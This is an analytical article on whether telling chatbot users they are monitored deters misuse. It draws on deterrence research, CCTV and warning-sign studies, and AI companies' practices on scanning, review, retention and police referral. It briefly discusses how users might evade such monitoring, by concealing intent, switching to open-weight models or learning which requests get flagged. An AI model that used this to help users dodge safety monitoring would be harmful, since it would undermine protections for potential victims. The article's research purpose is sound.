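# Does telling users they are monitored deter misuse of AI systems?

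## How a monitoring notice could change behaviour

Companies that run AI chatbots record what users type, scan the records for misuse and have staff read some of them. They sometimes ban users for misuse and occasionally call the police. Misuse means using an AI system in a way that breaks the provider's rules or the law and could harm others. A monitoring notice is any message telling people that someone records what they do or may review it. It might be in a privacy policy or next to the text box.

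A monitoring notice is meant to deter misuse by making people expect that they would be caught and punished. Few researchers have tested this directly on AI users, but many have studied deterrence among burglars, drivers and taxpayers. The theory of deterrence goes back to the eighteenth-century writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham.

Suppose a man who wants to read his former partner's messages starts asking a chatbot how to put hidden tracking software on her phone, then sees a notice that staff may review the conversation. He could drop the idea, ask only how such software works in general, or pretend that the phone is his own. He could also turn to another service or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker seeing how it is used. Or he could ignore the notice and send the request. A company that counts harmful requests on its own service might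 well record an improvement in the first four cases, but the danger to the woman has clearly gone away only if he drops the idea.

### The basic model

The standard account of his choice comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described offenders as people weighing gains against costs. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey the large literature that followed. In its simplest form, a person attempts the act when

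b > p × s

Here b is the gain the person expects, p is their perceived chance of getting caught, and s is the loss they would suffer if caught. The true chance may be far from p, but people act on p.

Suppose the man values reading the messages at 100 units, and puts the harm from losing his account, with some embarrassment and possible trouble with the police, at 2,000. Without a notice, he estimates the risk of this at 1 percent, so p × s is 20, well under 100, and he asks. If the notice raises his estimate to 10 percent, p × s becomes 200 and he doesn't ask. If he takes the notice for legal boilerplate and raises his estimate only to 4 percent, p × s is 80 and he still asks. With these figures, the notice deters him only if it raises his estimate above 5 percent.

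A monitoring notice does not improve the company's filters and usually does not change the penalty, so the main thing it can change is how likely users think they are to be caught. It can do that only if they see it, understand that it applies to them, and believe it. In New York City, 40 percent of people who received a summons failed to appear in court. The National Academies' *Criminal Justice System*, a review of behavioural research, reports that researchers redesigned the form to make the court date and the consequence of missing it stand out, and sent reminders by text message. The city issued 30,000 fewer arrest warrants. Many of the people who missed court had apparently forgotten the date or never understood the form, and a threat that people don't take in does not change their sense of the risk.

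The man's 10 percent is the product of three chances: that an automated system flags the conversation as possibly breaking the rules, that someone then reads it, and that the company then acts. If he puts those chances at 50, 40 and 50 percent, he gets 10 percent.

Reviewers' mistakes complicate this and affect innocent users too. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a reviewer looks at a conversation, and that punishment means a loss of 2,000. If reviewers let 30 percent of guilty users go and wrongly punish 30 percent of innocent ones, a guilty user expects to lose 140 and an innocent one 60. For someone who will keep using the service anyway, misuse adds only 80 to the expected loss, so a user who would gain 100 from it goes ahead. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that both kinds of error weaken deterrence, and that mistaken punishment also discourages lawful activity. For example, a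 woman who fears that her own phone has a tracker on it will not ask about tracking software if asking is worth 50 to her and carries an expected loss of 60.

### Certainty, severity and speed

In the formula, a tenfold increase in p, the probability of being caught, has the same effect as a tenfold increase in s, the severity of the punishment. Real offenders do not seem to respond that way. The usual starting point is a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) condensed for American lawmakers. Nagin restates the main result in *Deterrence*, writing that the certainty of being caught deters people and the severity of the punishment adds much less.

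Californians with two serious convictions, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than a comparable group, a modest effect for so severe a threat. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicide. In Florida, offending barely changed when people turned 18 and became subject to much harsher adult courts. An experiment in Minneapolis tested the certainty of punishment rather than its severity. It roughly doubled police patrols at randomly chosen high-crime spots, and crime calls there fell by 6 to 13 percent.

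Nearly all of this evidence on certainty concerns the chance of being caught, and Nagin thinks that most of the effect comes from police who are visible to a would-be offender before a crime happens. A notice beside a text box also appears before the act, but there is no officer to step in. Nagin suggests that being caught matters so much partly because an arrest can bring censure from family and friends and loss of standing, whatever the court later decides. A flag that nobody outside the company hears about has none of these effects, so the finding may not transfer well. Detection also has to lead to some consequence. In one randomised trial, people who owed court fines paid them when they faced imminent jail, a penalty that was unpleasant and close to certain, even though the stay was short.

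Speed is the least settled of the three. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks it second, after certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is more cautious, because few researchers have measured it and the theory is ambiguous. People would rather pay a fine later, but many would rather get other punishments over with. The three also depend on one another, which most research overlooks, according to *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), an essay introducing a book on deterrence theory. Multiplying certainty by severity captures part of this interaction, because a penalty of zero has no deterrent effect even when it is certain.

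The overall effect is usually weak, according to Tyler, a social psychologist who argues that fair treatment secures more compliance than threats do. In one study of drug laws that he cites, differences in perceived risk accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. He also reports an estimate that a risk below roughly 30 percent has little or no influence on behaviour. If that held for chatbots, the man in the example would not care whether his risk was 1 percent or 10, and the arithmetic above would be wrong for him. The National Academies' chapter describes similar tipping points that shifted with the probability people started from, so the 30 percent figure should not be taken as a constant.

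The effect of a threat also depends on who receives it. Tyler finds deterrence more effective against crimes with an economic motive than against acts in the heat of the moment, and Apel (2022), in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes that emotionally or socially charged situations weaken the link between perceived risk and behaviour. On this account, a monitoring notice is more likely to deter a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write fifty letters a day than a man acting in a jealous rage.

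The most encouraging figures come from focused deterrence, in which police tell particular people that they are being watched and what will happen if they offend again. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 controlled evaluations, reports a 23 percent reduction in crime. These programmes combine the warning with enforcement and community work, so the reduction cannot be credited to the warning alone. A general on-screen notice also does not single anyone out, as the police warnings do.

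### Routes that do not depend on getting caught

A notice could also work on someone who never thinks about p at all.

A monitoring notice can remind people of a rule. In the nearest large test of such reminders, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 British and American participants in an online tax game with real money at stake. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other eleven made no significant difference, so wording evidently matters a good deal. A notice would probably be less effective than an oath, because people only read it and don't commit to anything.

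A monitoring notice can interrupt an impulse. In Chicago, young men at risk of offending attended sessions that taught them to slow down and think before reacting. According to the National Academies' chapter, they had 28 to 35 percent fewer arrests overall and 45 to 50 percent fewer for violent crime, even though the penalties had not changed. But these reductions came from repeated training, and a pop-up makes users pause for perhaps two seconds.

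A monitoring notice could also work through shame. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who break a moral rule tend to feel guilty, and dislike the disapproval of anyone who sees them do it. Some psychologists have argued that even a picture of eyes makes people behave better. *Big brother*, a study of surveillance and vision, cites a meta-analysis in which images of eyes were associated with 35 percent less antisocial behaviour and cameras with 16 percent less. Two other papers did not find this effect. *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* reports a failed replication, and *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* is the closer parallel to a chatbot because its setting was online. Neither paper rules out that people feel shame when a real person may read what they write. "A member of staff may read this" could well feel different from "we use automated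 systems", but these studies do not test that.

Finally, a notice could increase misuse. A threat can provoke resentment, and a resentful person may break a rule they would otherwise have kept. Tyler argues that people who obey an authority because they see it as legitimate stop thinking in those terms once it talks only of penalties. They may then decide that breaking the rule is worth the penalty. He does not think this is inevitable. In one study, police trained in fair and respectful treatment saturated high-crime areas, and crime fell while police legitimacy rose. This suggests that explaining why users are monitored may matter as much as telling them that they are, though that is an extrapolation from policing.

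### Telling people and watching them

A company can monitor users secretly, or announce monitoring that it rarely carries out. Secret monitoring cannot deter anyone at first, but it can stop misuse by catching people and removing their accounts, and others may then hear about it. Most studies cannot separate the effect of a notice from the effect of monitoring, because the sign and the camera go up together. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a digest of camera research, lists several ways cameras might reduce crime and notes that the underlying reviews tested none of them.

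Timing can help separate the effect of believing a measure is in place from the effect of the measure itself. In *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, Smith, Clarke and Pease reviewed evaluations of crime prevention projects and found 52 with enough detail to show when crime began to fall. In 22 of them, it fell before the measure started. In one scheme, crime in car parks dropped after bicycle patrols were announced but before the first patrol. A measure that has not started cannot have caught anybody, so belief looks like the cause. Smith and colleagues also list other possible explanations: authorities tend to act when crime is at a peak that would have passed anyway, seasons change, and parts of a project often begin before the official date. Only seven of the 22 cases came with a stated reason for the early fall.

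Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The role of publicity in crime prevention*, used data from 21 burglary prevention projects in the north of England. Changes in the amount of publicity predicted changes in the burglary rate, even after they allowed for each project's spending per household and the trend in the wider police area. They also describe a study that separates the effect of a warning from that of enforcement more clearly, in which researchers put up speed camera signs where there were no cameras. About half of the drivers surveyed said they had slowed down because they thought they were more likely to get caught, though they may have overstated how much the signs affected them.

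A notice can probably have an effect of its own, but that effect may still depend on earlier enforcement that made the notice believable. In the English town of Stockton, police used decoy cars to catch thieves and publicised the operation only later. Vehicle crime fell further once the publicity began, and Smith and colleagues suspect that the publicity worked because the earlier arrests had made it plausible.

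### What else can happen

Several outcomes can look like deterrence from inside the company, or can undo it.

Restrictive deterrence means offending less often, less seriously or more carefully, without stopping. For example, a man might ask how tracking software works but not how to install it. Whether a notice encourages this depends partly on the penalties. Polinsky and Shavell observe that people have a reason to choose the lesser harm when the greater one carries a heavier penalty. A notice that threatens the same ban for all misuse gives them no such reason.

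Concealment means continuing on the same service in a form that is harder to detect, as when a user says that someone else's phone is his own. It overlaps with offending "more carefully". It also makes the company's figures misleading, because flags fall while the harm stays the same.

A monitoring notice could displace misconduct to another place, time, method or service instead of ending it. For example, a user might download an open-weight model and ask that instead. Suppose an answer from the monitored service is worth 100 to him, less 20 for the risk of being caught. The downloaded model gives a worse answer, worth 60 to him, but carries no risk. Before the notice, he prefers the monitored service. Afterwards, the risk he perceives outweighs the value of its answer, so he switches. Nagin cites a review of nine evaluations of street policing that found no material shift of crime to neighbouring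 areas. Displacement may be more likely among AI users, because changing chatbots takes a minute, while a burglar who changes district has to learn new streets.

Deterrence decay is the weakening of a measure's effect as people grow used to it or learn how little follows from it. A user who has read the same notice for a month without consequence might type whatever he likes. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced the offence until the public realised the risk of being caught was still low, after which the offence returned to its old level. According to the National Academies' chapter, such measures work at first because people dislike unknown odds. They hold back while they cannot tell how likely arrest is, and resume once they can. If so, a vague notice should work best when it is new.

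A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activity because they think someone is watching. For example, a woman who fears there is a tracker on her phone might read the notice and decide not to ask how to find it. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) reports that some participants in a study posted less often, expressed less emotion and chose more "appropriate" language after learning that researchers were monitoring their social media use. He expects the same of people who confide in chatbots. That is a reasonable guess, but the participants were posting where others could already see them, and people may have more to hold back in a private conversation with a chatbot.

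## What AI companies record, review and tell users

How much a user has to fear from a monitoring notice depends on what the company does with the conversation. If the man in the earlier example ignores the notice and sends his question about tracking software, his message may pass through several stages, and he will see no sign of most of them.

### From the text box to the police

The company first stores the message and the chatbot's reply on its servers, and software then scans the message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless", and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. It also lists blocklists and reasoning models that work through a conversation at greater length.

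Anthropic also runs classifiers in real time. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, writes that the company also uses software to condense an account's individual chats into one summary. This can draw attention to someone whose messages look harmless individually, such as a user producing hundreds of similar posts for an influence campaign.

If the software finds a possible violation, it flags the conversation and a trained reviewer reads it. At OpenAI, the reviewer also sees the surrounding messages and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour, because software can detect a worrying signal without determining what the person meant. For example, a novelist's murder scene may use many of the same words as a real plan. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case on for a closer look. OpenAI does not say how often each outcome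 occurs, so the man cannot work out his own risk from this description.

When OpenAI decides to ban a user, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI mentions no warning before a ban for violence, so the ban may be the user's first sign that anyone read the chat. Until then, the user will probably see only the chatbot declining to answer, which can happen whether or not the chat was flagged.

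A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its reviewers don't need to find a stated target, weapon and date. OpenAI would probably not report the man with the tracking software. He may well be planning a crime, but a question about spyware doesn't by itself suggest imminent violence.

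The police can also ask the company for user data. Under a policy in force since 1 January, OpenAI (2026) gives user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury.

### How long the records last

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives unusually exact retention periods for consumer chats. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. If the user allows Anthropic to train models on their chats, the company may keep them for up to five years in a form that does not identify the user. If a classifier flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

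Private modes change less than their names suggest. Anthropic does not train on Incognito chats, but it does not list them as exempt from the rule on flagged chats. OpenAI keeps Temporary Chats for up to about 30 days, according to Christakis, and xAI deletes Private Chats with its chatbot Grok after about the same time unless it has a legal, compliance or safety reason to keep them. Providers generally reserve some access during this period to prevent abuse. A user who sees the word "Incognito" might still conclude that nobody is watching. The label would then have the opposite effect to a monitoring notice, because it would lower the perceived risk of being caught much more than the actual risk.

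Business customers have separate terms. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard retention limit of 30 days for data from the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Some customers negotiate an agreement that Anthropic will retain nothing. Others use services, such as file storage, that keep data for as long as the customer wants. Anthropic can also keep data longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Someone typing into a shop's chatbot may not know that it uses Claude, and is unlikely to have read Anthropic's terms.

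Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, compared the terms of five consumer chatbots as of February 2026. He relied on what the companies publish and did not audit their practices. Companies revise these terms often, and Anthropic has since introduced a new privacy policy.

| Chatbot | Where the company discloses human review | How long it keeps reviewed or flagged chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Mainly policies and help pages; on-screen wording varies | No separate period |
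| Gemini (Google) | Bold warning in its Privacy Hub, plus policy text | Up to 3 years after review, even if the user deletes their activity |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Mainly help pages and privacy materials | Up to 2 years after a flag; scores up to 7 years |
| Grok (xAI) | Help pages and policy text | No separate period |
| DeepSeek | Policy text | No clear period |

The Gemini and Claude retention periods cover somewhat different things. Google's three-year period applies to chats that a person has reviewed, often to improve the product. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before review, so a reviewer can't easily ban the user. Anthropic also removes the link to the user before review but makes exceptions for safety. In Florida, a referral from its reviewers led deputies to a woman's home.

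### Where the notices are

Google's wording is the plainest of the five. The company asks users not to enter confidential information or "any data you wouldn’t want a reviewer to see". Christakis treats this as the benchmark and says Gemini is the only one of the five that warns users in the interface. But the text he quotes comes from the Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, a page on Google's support site, so users who go straight to the text box could miss it.

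Google also wrote the warning with privacy in mind. In it, the company asks people to protect their own secrets but does not mention misuse or any consequence that might deter it, such as a ban or police involvement. The man might take the warning as advice to leave out his former partner's name.

OpenAI has been more explicit about consequences, though not where many users would look. Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, found the disclosure in the middle of a long blog post about ChatGPT and mental health. OpenAI wrote that it sends the conversations of users who plan to harm others to a small team that can ban those users, and that it may refer imminent threats to the police. Many readers were furious, which suggests they had not expected this. OpenAI's 2026 statement on community safety is on its own page, but users still have to leave the chat to read it.

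Users can ask the chatbots themselves, though chatbots are unreliable on their own makers' practices. In February, Christakis asked all five how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak to other users. Each first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions. DeepSeek's chatbot advised him to assume that others could read anything he typed. His question was about leaks rather than monitoring, but a user who read only the first line of an answer would come away reassured.

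Users also don't usually find out whether anyone has reviewed a particular chat. Christakis recommends a standard notice in the interface and, where feasible, a message to the user when a chat goes to a reviewer. The message might deter misuse more, because it proves to users that their own chats can be reviewed, which they would otherwise have to take on trust from the notice. But it would also teach users which requests attract attention, and some would use that to conceal the next one.

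### What users know and believe

Early in 2026, Christakis could find no large, nationally representative study of what users think happens to their conversations. The closest study since then is DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults, conducted online in June 2026. DuckDuckGo asked whether they knew six facts about AI chats, including that courts and police can subpoena chats and that employees can review them. Only 25 percent knew about subpoenas. About 43 percent knew none of the six facts, so at most 57 percent could have known that employees can review chats. Among self-described active AI users, a third knew none.

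DuckDuckGo promotes its chatbot service as private, so it benefits from results like these. Its survey set quotas for age, gender and region but did not weight the answers. However, some of the likely errors run against the company's interest by making awareness look higher than it is. People often claim to have known a fact that someone has just told them, and members of an online panel are probably more at ease with technology than the average adult.

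The six facts DuckDuckGo asked about also leave out the ones that matter most for deterrence, which are that companies scan chats for misuse, ban users, and go to the police on their own initiative. Someone who knows about subpoenas may still think that nobody looks at a chat until the police ask for it.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found more suspicion. On average, they doubted that their conversations would stay private, and 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35 percent their finances and 13 percent legal questions.

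These figures suggest that merely telling people their chats may not be private may do little, since many already suspect that and type sensitive things anyway. But they are weak evidence about misuse, because someone who asks for help with a fraud could lose much more if a reviewer reads the chat than someone who mentions their blood pressure. The figures also don't show what people held back, and those who confided most may have been the least suspicious.

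In the experimental part of the study, each participant rated 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Tran and colleagues varied seven details at random. People objected less when the sharer had asked for consent, made the data anonymous or removed personal information. Their ratings showed no detectable difference between sharing with a hospital and with a government agency, or between sharing for advertising and for fighting terrorism. This result fits poorly with the suggestion from policing research that authorities gain cooperation by explaining their reasons. A company may not win much acceptance just by saying it monitors chats to prevent violence. However, the scenarios concerned sharing with outsiders, and people may judge a company's own safety checks differently.

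### Two cases that reached the news

People who don't read policies may judge the risk more from the news. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.5 million posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which users became more alert to privacy after reports of security incidents. Two cases in 2026 also gave users reason to think about the police.

In the more recent case, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) dates the message to 5:10 a.m. on 26 September. About twenty hours later, she allegedly wrote that she had got a new gun. Investigators wrote in the arrest report that Anthropic's platform picked up the statements and that a human team reviewed them and contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested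 her at home. By 30 September she faced a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison.

Nearly everything public about Anthropic's part in this case comes from the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not commented publicly on the case as of 5 October. Anthropic has confirmed its general policy, which is that it may share personal data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. This is broader than OpenAI's policy on government requests, which refers to danger of death or serious injury.

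It is also hard to tell how often this happens. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted at least three such conversations that had reached police since August. Anthropic publishes figures on government requests and reported no emergency requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025. But those figures leave out the referrals that Anthropic makes itself, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) notes in a passage from Downing's article. Users therefore cannot use the figures to estimate the chance of a referral.

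The sheriff said the woman had told his office that she used AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers that she did not know Anthropic's employees could read her chats. If he is right, she perceived almost no risk, and nothing in the privacy policy could have deterred her. The sheriff then used the arrest to warn all users, including those who use AI as a diary lawfully, that "you are never truly anonymous". The police in Stockton had some success publicising their decoy cars in the same way, but nobody has shown a similar effect among chatbot users.

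In the other case, monitoring failed to prevent violence. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

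The flagged conversations are not public. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, writes that they described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI confirmed only that the account had raised concern about possible violent intentions, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general complained that the company had refused to share the chat history with her government, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

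British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended calling the police. O'Leary's letter contains neither claim, but she writes that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account to the police today.

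She also confirms that the shooter had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. CIPPIC goes further, referring to continued use through "various accounts" after the ban. Either way, the ban did not keep the shooter off the service. Probably no penalty would have deterred a person who was prepared to die. In a case like this, monitoring can help mainly by leading someone to intervene, rather than by deterring the user.

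### What a ban costs

The earlier example used one figure, 2,000, for everything the man stood to lose. In practice a ban and a police referral differ enormously in both likelihood and cost, so it helps to separate them. He goes ahead if

b > (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂)

Here p₁ is his estimate of the chance of a ban, and s₁ is how bad a ban would be for him. The same quantities for a police referral are p₂ and s₂.

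Suppose he can replace a banned account with a new email address and ten minutes' work, and he counts that work and the loss of his old chats as a loss of 20 units. Reading the messages is still worth 100 units to him. If he expects to get his answer before the ban arrives, the ban cannot deter him even if he is certain it will come. Better scanning would not help, because p₁ cannot rise above 100 percent.

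The user may also consider the risk of being referred to the police. If he counts a referral as a loss of 50,000 and puts its chance at one in a thousand, the expected loss is 50. A 10 percent chance of a ban adds 2, bringing the total to 52, and he asks. If a story like the one from Florida convinces him that the chance of a referral is three in a thousand, the total rises to 152 and he doesn't ask.

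In theory, then, almost all of the deterrent comes from the police, but a severe penalty with a tiny probability is the kind of threat that deterred poorly in the research Nagin reviewed. Many people would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance as zero. They might overestimate it after a vivid news story, but there is little reason to expect that to last.

A company can instead make the ban itself a heavier penalty by finding out who its users are. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

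A security firm that loses access to Mythos can't return with just a new email address. If access is worth 10,000 units to the firm, a 10 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 1,000, even if the police are never involved. The firm may also think it is more likely to be caught, since it has told Anthropic who it is. OpenAI's efforts to find a banned user's other accounts also strengthen deterrence, but they are weaker when someone can sign up under another identity, and they failed in the Tumbler Ridge case.

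When one employee misuses the model, the firm loses its access, but the employee suffers only if the firm finds out who did it. People with bad intentions may also never apply for verified access, or Anthropic may turn them down, so a low rate of misuse on Mythos would not show that the fear of losing access deters anyone.

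## Cameras and warning signs in public places

Police forces and councils have put up cameras and warning signs for decades, and researchers have counted crimes before and after. These studies provide a lot of evidence on how people behave when they know someone may be watching. Most concern theft rather than anything a chatbot user might do, so how each measure worked matters as much as the size of its effect.

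### Forty years of cameras

Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, pooled 76 evaluations of closed-circuit television (CCTV), 34 of them from Britain and 24 from the United States. Each evaluation counted crimes before and after the cameras went up, both in the area with cameras and in a comparison area without them. The pooled result is a ratio of this form:

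(A₁ × B₂) / (A₂ × B₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of crimes in the camera area before and after the cameras were installed, and B₁ and B₂ are the corresponding numbers for the comparison area. A ratio of 1 means the cameras made no difference. The ratio for car parks was 1.59. If crime in the comparison areas had stayed at 100 offences, crime in the car parks would have fallen from 100 to 63, a 37 percent reduction.

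Across all settings the ratio was 1.14, which the College of Policing reports as 13 percent less crime. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, convert the same ratio using different assumptions and get 10 percent. The College's breakdown shows a lot of variation around the average.

| Setting, crime or type of scheme | Evaluations | Change in crime |
|---|---|---|
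| Car parks | 8 | 37% less |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% less |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant change |
| Drug crime | 6 | 20% less |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% less |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant change |
| Disorder | 6 | No significant change |
| Cameras that staff watched live | 54 | 15% less |

The lack of a clear effect on violence fits Tyler's finding that threats work less well on people acting in the heat of the moment. However, cameras may reveal fights that nobody would have reported, which would hide a real fall in violence. An AI company has the same problem when it improves its classifiers, because flags can go up while misuse stays the same.

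The car park figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight evaluations, six of them British, and its margin of error runs from about 5 percent to 58 percent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* also summarises a 2017 review by Alexandrie of seven randomised or natural experiments, which are better at ruling out other causes. The pattern in those experiments was nearly the reverse, with crime falling by 24 to 28 percent in public streets and some subway stations but cameras having no effect in parking facilities. Councils often improve a car park's lighting and fencing when they install cameras, so the reductions in the older studies may have come from those improvements rather than the cameras.

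The 76 evaluations support this suspicion. Crime fell by 34 percent where cameras were combined with several other measures. Cameras alone had a ratio of 1.08, which was not quite statistically significant.

Displacement of crime to nearby areas was uncommon. Of the 50 evaluations that could have detected it, six found evidence of it, while 15 found that crime also fell in nearby areas without cameras.

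### Who is watching the screens

The most useful comparison for AI companies is between cameras that staff watch live and cameras that only record. Live monitoring was associated with 15 percent less crime, and recording alone with almost no difference (a ratio of 1.02).

A thief can't tell by looking which kind a camera is. If cameras worked only by making thieves feel watched, both kinds should do about equally well, at least until word got around. The gap suggests that much of the effect comes from how people respond to what the camera shows. An operator may send a guard who interrupts the theft, or the police may arrest the thief, and other thieves may hear about it.

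That remains an inference, since the evaluations didn't test any of the proposed mechanisms. Recorded crime might also fall because cameras prompt drivers to lock their cars, or show residents that somebody is looking after the area. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask offenders how likely they thought they were to get caught, or compare real cameras with convincing dummies.

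The comparison is also flawed because, as Gaffney and colleagues note, none of the British evaluations covered cameras that only recorded, and British schemes did better in general, with a ratio of 1.26. Some of the apparent benefit of live monitoring could therefore be due to other differences between Britain and elsewhere.

How well live monitoring works also depends on the response to it. Gaffney and colleagues describe a study of 13 English schemes in which control rooms often had no direct line to the police. Operators in those rooms who saw a crime happening could only dial 999, and their calls got no priority. Operators also thought offenders could easily avoid cameras that rotated automatically.

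Automatic number-plate readers are closer to the way AI companies scan conversations, because software checks every passing car and alerts a person only when it finds a match. Researchers writing in City Journal compared 216 American police agencies that had installed these cameras with about 1,800 that had not. In the first year, car theft fell by about 11 percent relative to the comparison agencies. The cameras may have deterred thieves or helped police catch the few who steal many cars. Agencies also chose when to install the cameras, and many may have done so when car theft was unusually high and likely to fall anyway.

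### Eleven years in Newark

The evaluations in the meta-analysis tracked the effects of cameras for 17 months on average, and none for more than five years, so they provide little evidence on whether deterrence fades over time.

Newark, New Jersey, installed its cameras in five phases between 2007 and 2010. Two operators, supervised by a police sergeant, watched the live footage on every shift, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025) followed the results for 11 years in *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?* They compared the areas in view of the cameras with other places, weighted so that their combined crime record matched that of the camera areas before installation.

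Car theft fell in the first two years, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 percent of the time). The drop was significant in years three and four but later faded.

The effect of Newark's cameras seems to have grown before it shrank, whereas simple decay would have made them most effective when they were new. *An Ecological Model of Place-based Deterrence* (2025) separates decay that starts while the police are still there from decay after they leave. Only the first kind could apply in Newark, because the cameras stayed in place, and even that does not fit the early growth well. Piza and colleagues call this pattern a "sleeper effect" and suggest that the cameras needed time to deter anyone. Perhaps thieves had to see other thieves get arrested before they took the cameras seriously.

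The evidence for a delayed effect is thin. Results with p = 0.08 and just under 0.05 can come from effects of almost the same size, so the fall in car theft may not have grown at all. Testing several crimes over several periods also makes a false positive more likely. With three crimes and three periods, for example, at least one of the nine tests would be significant about 37 percent of the time even if the cameras did nothing, assuming the tests were independent. If the effect is delayed, though, a company that tested a monitoring notice for a month and found nothing might have stopped too early.

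Earlier studies of the same cameras also had conflicting results. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, summarises one from 2011 that found no significant difference in car theft and one from 2016 that found a significant fall in the first year.

Robbery also appeared to move to nearby areas in the first two years (p = 0.09), as did theft from cars in years nine to eleven (p = 0.06), though neither shift was statistically significant. An evaluation of average length would have ended before the second shift. Piza and colleagues suggest that offenders may behave inconspicuously in view of a fixed camera and offend just outside its view.

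The effect of a measure does not always fade. *Can deterrence persist?* followed a randomised street lighting experiment for three years and found that the reduction in crime lasted, without more arrests. Street lights keep working even on people who have stopped noticing them, because the lights still let passers-by see what is going on, which a notice does not do.

### Signs with nothing behind them

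A sign without a camera is the closest physical equivalent of a monitoring notice. *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’* (Nettle, Nott and Bateson, 2012) reports a test of large signs above the bicycle racks at three places at Newcastle University where thieves were especially active. The signs showed a pair of staring male eyes, the words of the paper's title, the name "Operation Crackdown" and the logo of the local police. The operation consisted only of the signs. The university did not change its cameras or patrols, so any effect had to come from the signs.

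In the following year, thefts at the three places fell by 62 percent. On the rest of the campus they rose by 65 percent.

It would be easy to subtract one figure from the other and conclude that the signs made theft 3 percent worse. But the two percentages are shares of different totals. If the rest of the campus had started with 300 thefts, a 65 percent rise would have meant 195 more, and the signs would have been a disaster. If it had started with three, the rise would have been about two thefts and hardly worth mentioning. The real counts were these:

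| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three places with signs | 39 | 15 | 24 fewer |
| Rest of the campus | 31 | 51 | 20 more |
| Place not recorded | 0 | 2 | 2 more |
| Whole campus | 70 | 68 | 2 fewer |

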